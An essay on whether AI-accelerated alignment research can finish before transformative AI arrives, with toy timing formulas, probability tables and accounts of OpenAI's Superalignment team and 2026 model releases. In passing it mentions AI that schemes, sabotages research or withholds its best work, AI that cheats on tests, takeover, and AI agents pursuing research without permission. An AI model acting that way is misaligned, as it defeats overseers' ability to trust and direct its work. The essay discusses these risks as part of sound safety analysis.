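# AI-accelerated alignment research and the chance of finishing before transformative AI

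## What the argument says

Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and adhere to human values (Fortune, 2026). Many alignment researchers feel that they are working against a deadline. They expect companies to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and they fear that such a powerful system could do irreversible harm if it had the wrong aims. Present alignment methods depend on people judging what the AI does. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that people will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, and that it had no solution.

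A research program is a sustained effort towards some result, such as a theory of what it is for a machine to have a goal or a method for detecting when a model lies. The work it requires is the number of years it would need at today's pace. It finishes in time if it reaches its result and convinces people of it before transformative AI arrives. OpenAI counted the alignment problem as solved only when the evidence and arguments would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. That seems right, since a correct theory will not change what developers build if none of them has had time to check it.

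*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* grants the appeal of the simple view that short timelines make long research programs nearly worthless, then rejects it. By that reasoning, a program that needs 20 years of work will be only two-fifths done if transformative AI arrives in 8 years, and two-fifths of a theory is often no use to anyone. It would follow that a young researcher should choose something that takes five years, and that a funder should pay for that instead.

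There is good reason to doubt the simple view's assumption that the pace of research will stay fixed for all eight years. AI systems already write code and run experiments, and they should get better at both as transformative AI comes nearer. As an invented example, suppose the program runs at today's pace for six years and then, with AI doing most of the labour, seven times as fast for the last two. It then does 6 + 14 = 20 years of work and finishes just as transformative AI arrives. The last two years are the window, the time in which AI is good enough to speed up the research, and they supply 70 per cent of the work. With a window of one year, the same program would end six years of work short. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the length of the window and the size of the speed-up, and a simple probability model can show how much.

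Some people draw a stronger conclusion, reported in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, that most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. The essay attributes this view to a lack of ideas among the people who repeat it, though it admits that the reasoning has a certain logic. The example above does not support the view, because without the six slow years the program would end six years short, however fast the last two went.

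### Four premises

The reply to the simple view works for a given program only if all of the following are true:

1. AI that is useful for research arrives before transformative AI does, and early enough to matter.
2. Somebody applies it to alignment.
3. People can trust what it produces.
4. The program is of a kind that AI can advance.

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to expect that somebody will have an AI capable of doing the work for at least some period before any AI takeover. An AI able to take control away from people would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and would probably need to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. The argument doesn't establish how long that period would be. Carlsmith worries that it will be short, because once AI speeds up the building of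 AI, people, who are "slow" and "scarce", may run out of time.

There are signs that the period may already be starting. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI capability within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical fallback in case today's methods fail. The newsletter issue *AI #193* quotes a warning by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in the papers for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such papers, so the warning is weaker evidence than it may seem. If both are right, the AI that speeds up alignment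 research also makes transformative AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for that research. The last of the six cases to come, a forecast of which research speeds up first, bears most directly on this premise.

Useful AI advances alignment only if somebody assigns it to alignment research and pays for the computing. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, observes that every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use the AI itself to work out how to make AI safe. It is uncertain whether the companies will spend what the plan requires. Carlsmith lists too little time and too little investment among the ways the plan could fail even with a fully capable AI researcher, and he admits to having no clever answer. The proposal to leave unfinished theories for AI researchers to complete depends more than any other case on somebody choosing to commit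 scarce computing, because their human inventors never got the theories to work.

The premise that people can trust the AI's research is harder to establish. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's alignment work, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. If so, a person who could never have thought of a good idea can still recognize it among an AI's suggestions. The standard objection is that training an AI to produce research that looks promising to reviewers will produce research that looks promising, whether or not it is good. Carlsmith distinguishes several ways for this to go wrong. The AI may cheat on the test, or the reviewers may not know how to judge its output. The worst case is an AI that schemes, meaning it deliberately works against its developers, and so sabotages its research or holds back its best work.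 The main challenge to this premise is the argument by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that errors in automated alignment research would go unnoticed.

The remaining question is which programs AI can advance at all. The cases cover Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and report results with little human help), AI-written mathematical proofs, and agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals, decisions and agency are. The answer is unlikely to be the same for all three.

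### From takeoff speeds to Superalignment

By 2021 people in the field were writing about a "final crunch time", a last stretch of months or years in which most alignment work would happen. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris tied crunch time to the speed of takeoff, the passage from AI of modest importance to AI that matches or exceeds people across the board. In a slow takeoff, AI is already very important before it reaches that level. In a fast takeoff there is little in between, so researchers have no useful AI to help them and hardly any crunch time.

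Shlegeris thought that the work of alignment researchers depends on how fast takeoff is. If it is fast, alignment is like a normal research field, in which people try to solve a technical problem. If it is slow, today's researchers are in an unusual collaboration with a larger number of later ones, who will meet many of the same problems in commercial products and do the obvious things to address them. In that case, he thought it makes sense for today's researchers to work on whatever their successors are likely to miss. He later estimated that the decisive period would last one or two years.

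One reply to him raised a difficulty that no amount of AI labour removes. If safety research takes a year longer than takeoff, the result is bad even if takeoff lasts many years. Adding workers helps less than one might hope, because research needs calendar time as well as labour. Some steps must be done in sequence, and correct ideas can take decades to win acceptance, as plate tectonics did. An AI that thinks faster than people can shorten the thinking, but it is less clear that it can persuade people any sooner.

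Leike turned the general expectation into a plan in the same year. He proposed that researchers stop aiming at a complete solution and build a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is worth having. The product would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet, and it would not have to be completely honest about everything it knew, so long as it sometimes offered something helpful. Leike thought that a shortage of talent was the main thing holding alignment research back, and that an AI that could do the research would let an organisation turn computing power, and so money, into progress.

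He also named the plan's main weakness. Experimental alignment researchers spend most of their hours on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers, so a system that speeds up alignment research is probably similar in design to one that speeds up AI progress even more. He answered that developers would automate machine learning research anyway. That is plausible, but it implies that there may be little time to finish the alignment work.

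The plan seems circular, since it uses AI to make AI trustworthy. Carlsmith's defence is that an AI only as capable as a top researcher is easier to align than a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human. If people could align a superintelligence without AI help, they could surely align an AI researcher, and could use it to align a superintelligence faster. So Leike's plan can work whenever unaided research can, and may work even when unaided research can't. The first half of that claim is hard to dispute. The second half depends on whether an AI researcher is much easier to align than a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks so, but he accepts that others may not.

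OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. To align the first one, the team would need to find a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, check it for problematic behaviour and internal problems, and test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the methods caught them. The company promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to that date, over four years. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) discussed the same four-year deadline, which would have fallen in July 2027.

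Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the company never came close to providing the computing power it had promised. One said nobody had ever settled how to count it, so 20 per cent might have meant 20 per cent in each of four years or 5 per cent a year. Kahn also reported that executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said much the same under his own name, describing his team as "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power.

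The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. It never found out whether people could trust an automated alignment researcher, or what kinds of research such a system could do. OpenAI failed to put the resources into alignment that it had publicly promised. This is one episode, from a time when AI could do little research by itself, and a company with far better AI might find the same promise easier to keep. But the reply from OpenAI's leaders is a warning for slow theoretical programs in particular, because Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories of how to make future ones safe.

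OpenAI now has a broader goal. Fortune reports that by March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher that sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less human supervision. Some people hope such AI will find new ways to solve alignment, but many safety experts fear what else it will do.

### Three kinds of research

Whether AI can advance a research program depends largely on how people would recognize progress. If developers can tell good work from bad, they can train an AI to do good work, or keep adjusting the system in other ways until it improves. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people check its results.

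The easiest kind to check is what he calls "number go up" work, or metric-driven research, whose success can be read off a score. His main example is AI development, where developers measure how well a system predicts text from the internet and try to improve the score. Some alignment work is similar, since a developer can count how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks, then try to make this happen less often. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose failures of this sort for their experiments with Claude because public benchmarks for them already exist. They concede that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up alignment as a whole.

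Carlsmith also discusses empirical research, which he calls normal science. Experiments test its claims, but somebody still has to judge whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits other data, and what untested predictions it makes. Scientists disagree about these questions, but physicists and biologists have a good record of settling them, and Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research, such as the study of what goes on inside a model, resembles their fields. He is fairly optimistic about automating this work, partly because there is so much money in automating the other sciences, and methods for judging AI-written biology should carry over.

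Conceptual research addresses questions where neither experiments nor formal proof can do much to check the answer, so people reach a view by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate. Within alignment, they include theories of agency, accounts of how an AI might become dangerous, and overall arguments that a system is safe. He worries most about automating this kind of research because people have a poor record of settling such questions.

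Some alignment research changes from conceptual to empirical as models improve. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge were conceptual in 2018, when no model was good enough to try them on, but researchers can now test them. Mathematical work can also be partly conceptual. Checking a proof is comparatively easy, but if the theorem concerns "agency" or "deception", someone must still decide whether its definition captures what people were worried about, which no proof can settle.

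*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) keeps the empirical and conceptual categories and adds direct alignment work, the engineering needed to make a particular system better behaved, for instance by auditing its training data. Cotton-Barratt also counts benchmark design as conceptual work. Metric-driven research, which looks like the safest kind to hand to an AI, is therefore only as good as the metric somebody has chosen, and a developer who pushes hard on a flawed metric may end up with a worse system than one who trusted their own judgement. He thinks that once AI can do conceptual alignment research well, the problem will be approximately solved. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting there in stages. He expects that people can build a first trustworthy AI researcher without major conceptual advances, mostly by doing much more empirical research, and that this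 researcher could then test ways of judging conceptual work.

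## How the chance of finishing in time is calculated

Nobody knows when a research program will finish or when transformative AI will arrive, so we can only estimate the probability that the program finishes in time. Combining alignment researchers' estimates of how long the program will take with forecasters' estimates of when transformative AI will arrive can give a badly wrong answer if the calculation treats the two dates as independent. An invented example shows how.

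Suppose the program will finish in either 9 or 20 years, and transformative AI will arrive in either 10 or 30 years, with both dates in each pair equally likely. If the dates are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, and the program is late only when it takes 20 years and AI arrives in 10, so its chance of finishing in time is 75 per cent. If an early arrival always goes with an early finish, the program finishes in 9 years when AI arrives in 10, and in 20 years when AI arrives in 30, so the chance is 100 per cent. If an early arrival always goes with a late finish, the chance is 50 per cent. The separate forecasts for the program and for AI are the same in all three cases.

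Both kinds of link are plausible. AI that speeds up research should appear shortly before transformative AI does, so if transformative AI arrives early, the help also comes early and alignment research finishes sooner. A race between companies or countries would have the opposite effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition would direct most human and AI labour to making AI more capable, leaving less for safety. Transformative AI would then arrive early, with less alignment work done. Estimating how much the first link helps requires a model of how it works.

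### Work done before arrival

This model is deliberately simple, and its numbers are invented for illustration. A program needs W years of work at today's pace, and transformative AI arrives T years from now. During the last L years before then, called the window, AI helps the program advance k times as fast as today.

The program does T − L years of work before the window opens and k × L years of work inside it. These add up to T + (k − 1) × L. If arrival is less than L years away, the window has already opened and only T years of it are left, so the general formula uses whichever of T and L is smaller:

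work done by arrival = T + (k − 1) × min(T, L)

The program succeeds if this is at least W. The second term, the added years, is the extra work that AI makes possible, counted in years at today's pace.

Take a program that needs 20 years of work, with a fivefold speed-up and a window of two years. The added years are 4 × 2 = 8, so the program succeeds if transformative AI is at least 12 years away. Without AI's help it would need 20 years. The finish date now depends on the arrival date:

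| AI arrives in | Program finishes in | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | not in time | 4 years of work short |
| 12 years | 12 years | none |
| 16 years | 15.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 years | 18.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 30 years | 20 years | 10 years |

If AI arrives in 16 years, for instance, the window opens after 14. Six years of work remain at that point, which takes 1.2 years at five times today's pace.

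If AI arrives in 12 to 22 years, each extra year before arrival delays the program's finish by about ten months. The program therefore finishes only just in time across most of this range, so small errors in the assumptions matter a great deal. If AI arrives in 12 years and the window lasts 18 months instead of two years, the program ends two years of work short. If AI arrives after more than 22 years, the program finishes before the window opens and AI makes no difference to it.

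### From arrival dates to a probability

The simplest forecast assumes that transformative AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median arrival date is m years away, the chance that it takes at least t years to arrive is one half raised to the power t/m. A median of 8 years corresponds to a chance of about 8 per cent a year, and a median of 4 years to about 16 per cent.

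If the median arrival time for transformative AI is 8 years, the chance that it takes more than 20 years to arrive is 18 per cent, and the chance that it takes more than 12 is 35 per cent. AI's help, which shortens the program from 20 years to 12, therefore doubles the program's chance of finishing in time. With a median of 4 years, AI's help raises the chance fourfold, from 3 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Automation therefore matters more, relative to the program's unaided prospects, if transformative AI is expected soon, but the program will probably still fail.

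The four-year median is fairly close to what some forecasters expect, and the eight-year median is a good deal later. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios and forecasts, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Transformative AI in the sense used here would come somewhat later, perhaps by a year or two.

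The chance of finishing in time depends on the shape of the forecast as well as its median. In this example AI's help changes the outcome only if transformative AI arrives between 12 and 20 years from now, so the gain equals the probability of that interval. Suppose somebody thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 years. The program's chance without help is then 17 per cent, about the same as under constant odds with a median of eight years, but AI's help raises it to 50 per cent because more of the probability lies between years 12 and 20. Somebody certain that transformative AI will arrive within a decade should expect no gain from AI's help with this program. In *Writing*, a collection of short pieces, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for a very broad probability distribution over arrival dates. Anyone who holds such a distribution has good reason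 not to dismiss programs that need a decade or more.

### When AI can do only part of the work

So far AI has sped up the whole program, which is seldom realistic. An AI might write code ten times as fast as people while the people still take as long as ever to decide what to test and whether to believe the result. Let a be the share of the program's work, measured by the time it takes today, that AI speeds up k-fold. A year's worth of today's work then takes 1 − a years for the part that AI does not help with, plus a/k years for the part that it does. The overall speed-up is

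1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains from faster processors.

If AI speeds up half of a program's work tenfold, the whole program goes only 1.8 times as fast. Over a two-year window that adds 1.6 years of work. If the median arrival date for transformative AI is eight years away, the chance of finishing in time rises from 18 per cent to 20 per cent. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work tenfold, the program goes 5.3 times as fast and the chance rises to 37 per cent. Better AI helps little when half of the work stays slow, because even doing the other half instantly would only double the program's speed and raise the chance to 21 per cent.

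So for a slow theoretical program, the size of *a* matters more than the speed of the AI. One reason to expect a small *a* is that some steps must be done in sequence. In 2014, Ord listed this "serial depth" among the considerations that determine when work on reducing extreme risks is most useful.

A reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends working, before the window opens, on problems that a few years of effort could turn from hard to automate into easy to automate. In the example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the added years from 1.6 to 8.5. Researchers could therefore spend nearly seven years only on making the program easier to automate without leaving it worse off. This assumes that such preparation is possible, which may be false for questions that nobody knows how to state precisely.

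### What early human work is worth

The formula adds the work done by people to the work done with AI. The additive-versus-multiplicative essay argues that this may undervalue present research. In the alternative it describes, people increasingly supervise and judge AI systems' research, and how well they can do this limits progress. The better they understand the subject, the more they get out of the AI, so human understanding multiplies AI labour rather than adding to it.

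A break in research can set a program back much further if the later speed-up from AI depends on what people learned beforehand. Take the example in which transformative AI arrives in 12 years and a 20-year program finishes exactly on time, with ten years of ordinary research followed by two years at five times the pace. Suppose people stop working on the program for five of the first ten years. If the speed-up is still 5, the program does 5 + 10 = 15 years of work. If the speed-up falls to 2.5 because people did only half the earlier research, the program does 5 + 5 = 10 years of work, so the five-year break has lost it ten years of work instead of five.

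Another reply to the essay disputes that human understanding will be the limit for long. On this view, the main obstacle will probably be developers' reluctance to use a powerful AI that they cannot oversee safely, so better oversight methods would help with any given problem more than studying that problem would. The essay's author answers that nobody can say when two ways of using an AI carry the same chance of catastrophe, because there is no scientific way to measure that chance, and that progress on the fundamental problems would supply a way to measure it. Both could be right at different times, because people may understand the research better than the AI does early in the window and be unable to follow it at all later.

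Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, all else being equal, people should prefer earlier work and favour risks that might come soon, because nobody knows when a risk will have to be faced, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people are likely to join in later. AI researchers would greatly strengthen the last reason, since they could join in enormous numbers. But the argument depends on partial progress having some value. If a program is useless until it is complete, extra early work brings no benefit when the program will fall short anyway.

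### When AI also speeds up its own development

The formula so far ignores the possibility that the same AI will bring transformative AI closer. To include this effect, suppose the window ends after a fixed amount of capabilities work, say two years' worth at today's pace. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast, the window lasts 2/c years. Alignment research runs k times as fast as today during the window, so researchers complete 2k/c years' worth of alignment work at today's pace.

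If the two kinds of research speed up equally, this comes to two years of work, exactly what alignment researchers would have done with no help from AI. They work five times as fast for a fifth of the time. The added years depend only on how far k exceeds c. In the table, k is 5, the program needs 20 years of work, and the median arrival date would be eight years away if AI gave no help to anybody:

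| Speed-up of capabilities research (c) | Alignment work done in the window | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 35% |
| 2 | 5 years | 23% |
| 5 | 2 years | 18% |
| 10 | 1 year | 16% |

In the bottom row, the program would have a better chance of finishing in time if AI sped up neither safety nor capabilities research. The forecast *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research do, which would make c greater than k for at least part of the window.

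There are also reasons to hope that k could be larger than c. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that a company that automated its own research would progress about twenty times as fast for a few months or years. But he sees a substantial chance that it would speed up very little, because its AI researchers would all be waiting for experiments to run on the same limited supply of chips. Conceptual alignment research needs few large experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow it less, but its results are the hardest to check. A developer could also assign its AI researchers to alignment, which would raise k and lower c.

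The fixed-window formula, T + (k − 1) × min(T, L), suits a forecast that already accounts for AI speeding up AI research, while the shrinking-window formula suits one that ignores this, such as a forecast that extends the progress of human researchers at a steady rate. The fixed-window formula therefore suits the AI Futures Project's model, which includes the effect of automated research on the growth of AI capability. The project also said in August 2026 that its forecasts assume AI development will go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

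The two formulas agree when used correctly. Suppose that AI would arrive in 14 years if it gave no help to research, that the last two years' worth of capabilities work goes four times as fast, and that alignment research in that period goes five times as fast. The window then lasts six months, AI arrives in 12.5 years, and either formula gives 14.5 years of alignment work. Someone who combined the 14-year forecast with a full two-year window at five times the pace would get 22 years of work, and would wrongly conclude that a 20-year program will finish comfortably, when it would be more than five years short.

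### How long the window might last

The length of the window matters more in the fixed-window formula than any other number except a, and there is little direct evidence about it. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2023 that once AI can speed up research more than threefold, superintelligence will be "years or months away". He expected AI to become useful for alignment and capabilities research at about the same time, and he called worlds that depend on automated alignment research fundamentally scary. A threefold speed-up for two years would add four years of work. If the median time to arrival is eight years, that would raise a 20-year program's chance of finishing in time to 25 per cent.

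Most estimates of how long AI will take to go from useful to overwhelming are of the same order of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, uses a shorter period of 18 months, from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives this figure as an example and expresses high uncertainty about the speed.

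Brendan Halstead, who contributes to the same group's forecasts, adjusted his own in two ways that show how uncertain the length of this period is. In each simulated future, he capped it at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, partly because AI could also automate chip research. He then applied a six-month minimum with 25 per cent probability, to allow for unknown steps in AI research that must happen one after another. These figures are judgments, but they suggest that a window anywhere from a few months to several years is worth taking seriously.

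The effect on the 20-year program, with a fivefold speed-up and a median arrival date of eight years, is as follows:

| Length of the window | Latest arrival at which the program is still too late | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | just under 18 years | 21% |
| 1 year | just under 16 years | 25% |
| 18 months | just under 14 years | 30% |
| 2 years | just under 12 years | 35% |
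| 4 years | just under 4 years | 71% |

A four-year window is long enough for the whole program, because four years at five times the pace is 20 years of work. That fivefold pace is optimistic, since it requires AI to help with nearly everything. If AI speeds up only half of the work, even tenfold, the chance of finishing within four years is 23 per cent.

The same general forecast can give one program a long window and another almost none, because a program's window opens when AI becomes good at the kind of work it involves. The window may already have opened for research that is mostly programming, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their programmers. For a program that depends on judging whether a definition of agency is the right one, it may not open until AI is nearly as good as the best human experts at everything, which leaves very little time before transformative AI arrives.

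### A published model of the same problem

The closest published model is in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. In the model, a company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts, and takes the 18-month length of that period from the AI Futures Project. Over those 18 months, help from the company's own AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive for the same computing power. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each addition cuts the danger from every later AI system by a certain proportion. A month of safety research with 5 per cent of the company's computing power removes 8.3 per cent of the later danger.

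One of Gan's results has the same form as the condition that the work done must reach W. In Gan's example, regulators limit the monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the limit, so its danger must halve nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. Regulators can allow 30 months, the original 18 plus a further year before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no schedule meets both the limit and the deadline.

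Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. The figure of 8.3 per cent comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's guess that a particular kind of regulation would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent. Nobody has measured k for a whole alignment program either, so the illustration above has the same weakness. Gan's model also assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so multiplying the computing power for safety by 20 speeds up learning only 2.7 times.

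The models differ most in what counts as success. A program with a required amount of work W gains nothing until that work is complete, which suits a theory that is useless until finished. In Gan's model, every month of research makes AI somewhat safer, which suits practical work such as testing AI systems or finding and fixing bad behaviour. Gan's model also includes the danger of running powerful AI while the research goes on, whereas the simple formula treats all the time before transformative AI arrives as safe.

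A delay is more useful once AI has sped up the research. Suppose governments can delay transformative AI by one year. In the simple model, with a fivefold speed-up in a two-year window and a median arrival time of eight years, a delay now adds one year of work and raises the program's chance of finishing in time from 35 to 39 per cent. A delay during the window adds five years of work and raises the chance to 55 per cent. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that time late in the process is more useful because AI systems are smarter by then and can help with alignment.

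Finnveden gave a more extreme version in 2023. He imagined a cautious group of developers that stays a few months ahead of its rivals until further progress would be too dangerous, then stops and uses its AI for alignment research. Under his assumptions, each month of its lead would let the AI do as much work as 15,000 human researchers do in 15 months. He admitted that he had more or less made up his key number for how much AI output equals a second of a researcher's time. He also warned that the human supervisors might be too few or too slow to keep up. If supervision is a tenth of the work and stays at human speed, speeding up everything else fifteenfold makes the whole only about six times faster.

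Gan's calculations favour an earlier pause. If safety research stays equally productive throughout, a year-long pause in which the company moves its capabilities computing to safety does the most good at the very start of the 18 months, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. Tripling the productivity of safety research by the end of the period doesn't change the best time to start. Waiting helps noticeably only if, besides this tripling, half of what researchers learn early stops applying to the more powerful systems that come later. The best time to start is then about nine months in, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

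The results differ mostly because the assumptions do. In Gan's model, safety research becomes at most three times as productive, while the simple model assumes a fivefold speed-up. Gan's model also puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three months, so a dangerous system already exists during a late pause. A late pause therefore makes sense for someone who thinks that AI will greatly speed up alignment research and that developers can keep it under control during the pause, but someone who doubts either should prefer an early one.

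Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who published a model of the timing in 2026, expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months once researchers have the actual advanced system to study, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a return to roughly the earlier pace as the easy problems run out. If so, assuming a constant k overstates the benefit of long windows. A second year of delay would add less progress than the first, and a program still far from complete when the easy problems run out would move almost as slowly as it does today.

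## Leaving unfinished theories for AI researchers to complete

In *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (April 2025), Vladimir Nesov says he thinks it is reasonable to work on theories that people have no hope of making practical for decades, because AI researchers may be able to finish them. Once capable AI researchers exist, people can use even a "hopelessly incomplete" theory as a prompt to direct their work. If nobody has started on a subject, people will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The piece is only a few paragraphs long and contains no numbers.

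Nesov also thinks that people can direct AI along a line of research only as well as they understand that research, so partial progress is useful even if it just clears up confusion about what the question is. He describes present research as data for aligning the first AI-assisted or AI-run research efforts.

Suppose, in the simple model, that transformative AI arrives in four years, AI helps with research for the last two, and a program needs 20 years of work. If people work on it for the first two years, AI must fit the remaining 18 years of work into two, a ninefold speed-up. If people do nothing at first, the speed-up must be tenfold. The early human work reduces the required speed-up only slightly, so its value has to come from getting AI to work on the program at all, or from making AI much better at it.

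Nesov argues that slow research is worthwhile even if transformative AI arrives soon. He therefore doesn't need the usual defense, which is that AI might arrive late and even a modest chance of having 30 years justifies a 20-year program. His argument does require AI to speed up the research a lot. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to take over at least 89 per cent of the work to make the research nine times faster.

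The two defences are compatible. David Manheim, replying to Nesov, wrote that superintelligence could be far off even if AI close to human level comes soon, and that aligning the earlier system might not make the later one safe. He thought people were undervaluing some research because they treated their most likely scenario as almost certain.

Nesov applies the argument mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, the study of rational choice. He contrasts them with interpretability, which studies what goes on inside AI models, and AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing harm even if it has bad aims. Interpretability and control could plausibly be useful soon, so short timelines are no reason to abandon them. Agent foundations has much less to offer in the next few years, so the possibility of handing it to AI researchers changes its value most. It may also need more human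 direction, since experiments can do little to correct it, but that lack of feedback also makes it doubtful that AI can do it well.

The argument for leaving theories unfinished applies poorly to work that must be almost ready when the window opens. A safer kind of AI that is meant to replace the systems companies now build needs a promising theory, software, and evidence that it can compete. AI might supply much of this, but it would have to do so before companies had gone too far with their current design to switch.

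### Who will put AI to work on the theory

Nikola Jurkovic replied that somebody must choose to have AI agents pursue a theory. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect the theory, their AI workforce probably won't work on it, and the earlier research will have been wasted. Jurkovic acknowledged that the agents might see the theory's merits and persuade the leaders, or have enough freedom to pursue it without permission.

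In the simple model, AI's help raised the 20-year program's chance of finishing in time from 18 to 35 per cent. If there is an even chance that anyone assigns AI to the program, its overall chance of finishing in time is about 27 per cent. Persuading people to use AI on a theory can help as much as improving the theory.

Jurkovic drew three practical conclusions:

- Researchers should work on their credibility, and on a widely accepted account of how their theory would reduce the danger.
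- They should prepare to supervise AI agents. Companies may want human experts for this while AI is good at carrying out research but bad at managing it, and they are less likely to hire somebody without recognisable credentials or good relations with the company.
- They should put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap.

Jurkovic noticed that some of this advice conflicts, because engineering-heavy work may be the easiest way to impress a company.

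John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. No company has a lasting lead, he argued, and the best models don't stay private for long. If even one leading company sells access, researchers elsewhere can use a model that is nearly the best in the world, whatever that company's leaders think of the researchers' theories. On this view, theorists should learn to use AI researchers productively and worry less about pleasing companies.

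Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies hold the computing power and that, once AI can automate research, they will spend more of it on their own projects than on serving customers, so outside efforts will fall behind. Wentworth replied that several companies have plenty of computing power, and that developing models and using them are different skills, so it makes economic sense for developers to keep selling access to their models. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

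Thane Ruthenis described how public access might end anyway. If models became very useful for cyberattacks and people could still trick them into ignoring their safeguards, selling access could bring lawsuits and political trouble. Companies might then sell only to large, wealthy customers whose identity they had checked. Ruthenis also noted that a 90-day delay matters more when progress is faster, and could come to mean a gap as wide as the one between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He hoped that a company friendly to alignment research would get early access to the best models and share it with trusted researchers.

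### How companies released their strongest models in 2026

Events in 2026 bore out much of what Ruthenis feared. That spring, Anthropic decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. Anthropic instead offered it to members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software. The newer partners described in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* all maintain code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, so a decision theorist would not qualify.

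The restriction did not last long, as Wentworth would have predicted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months later Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. But the US government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline within days of unveiling them. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the government let Mythos 5 return to a small group on 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable. That day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, though it expected to offer the model more broadly within weeks.

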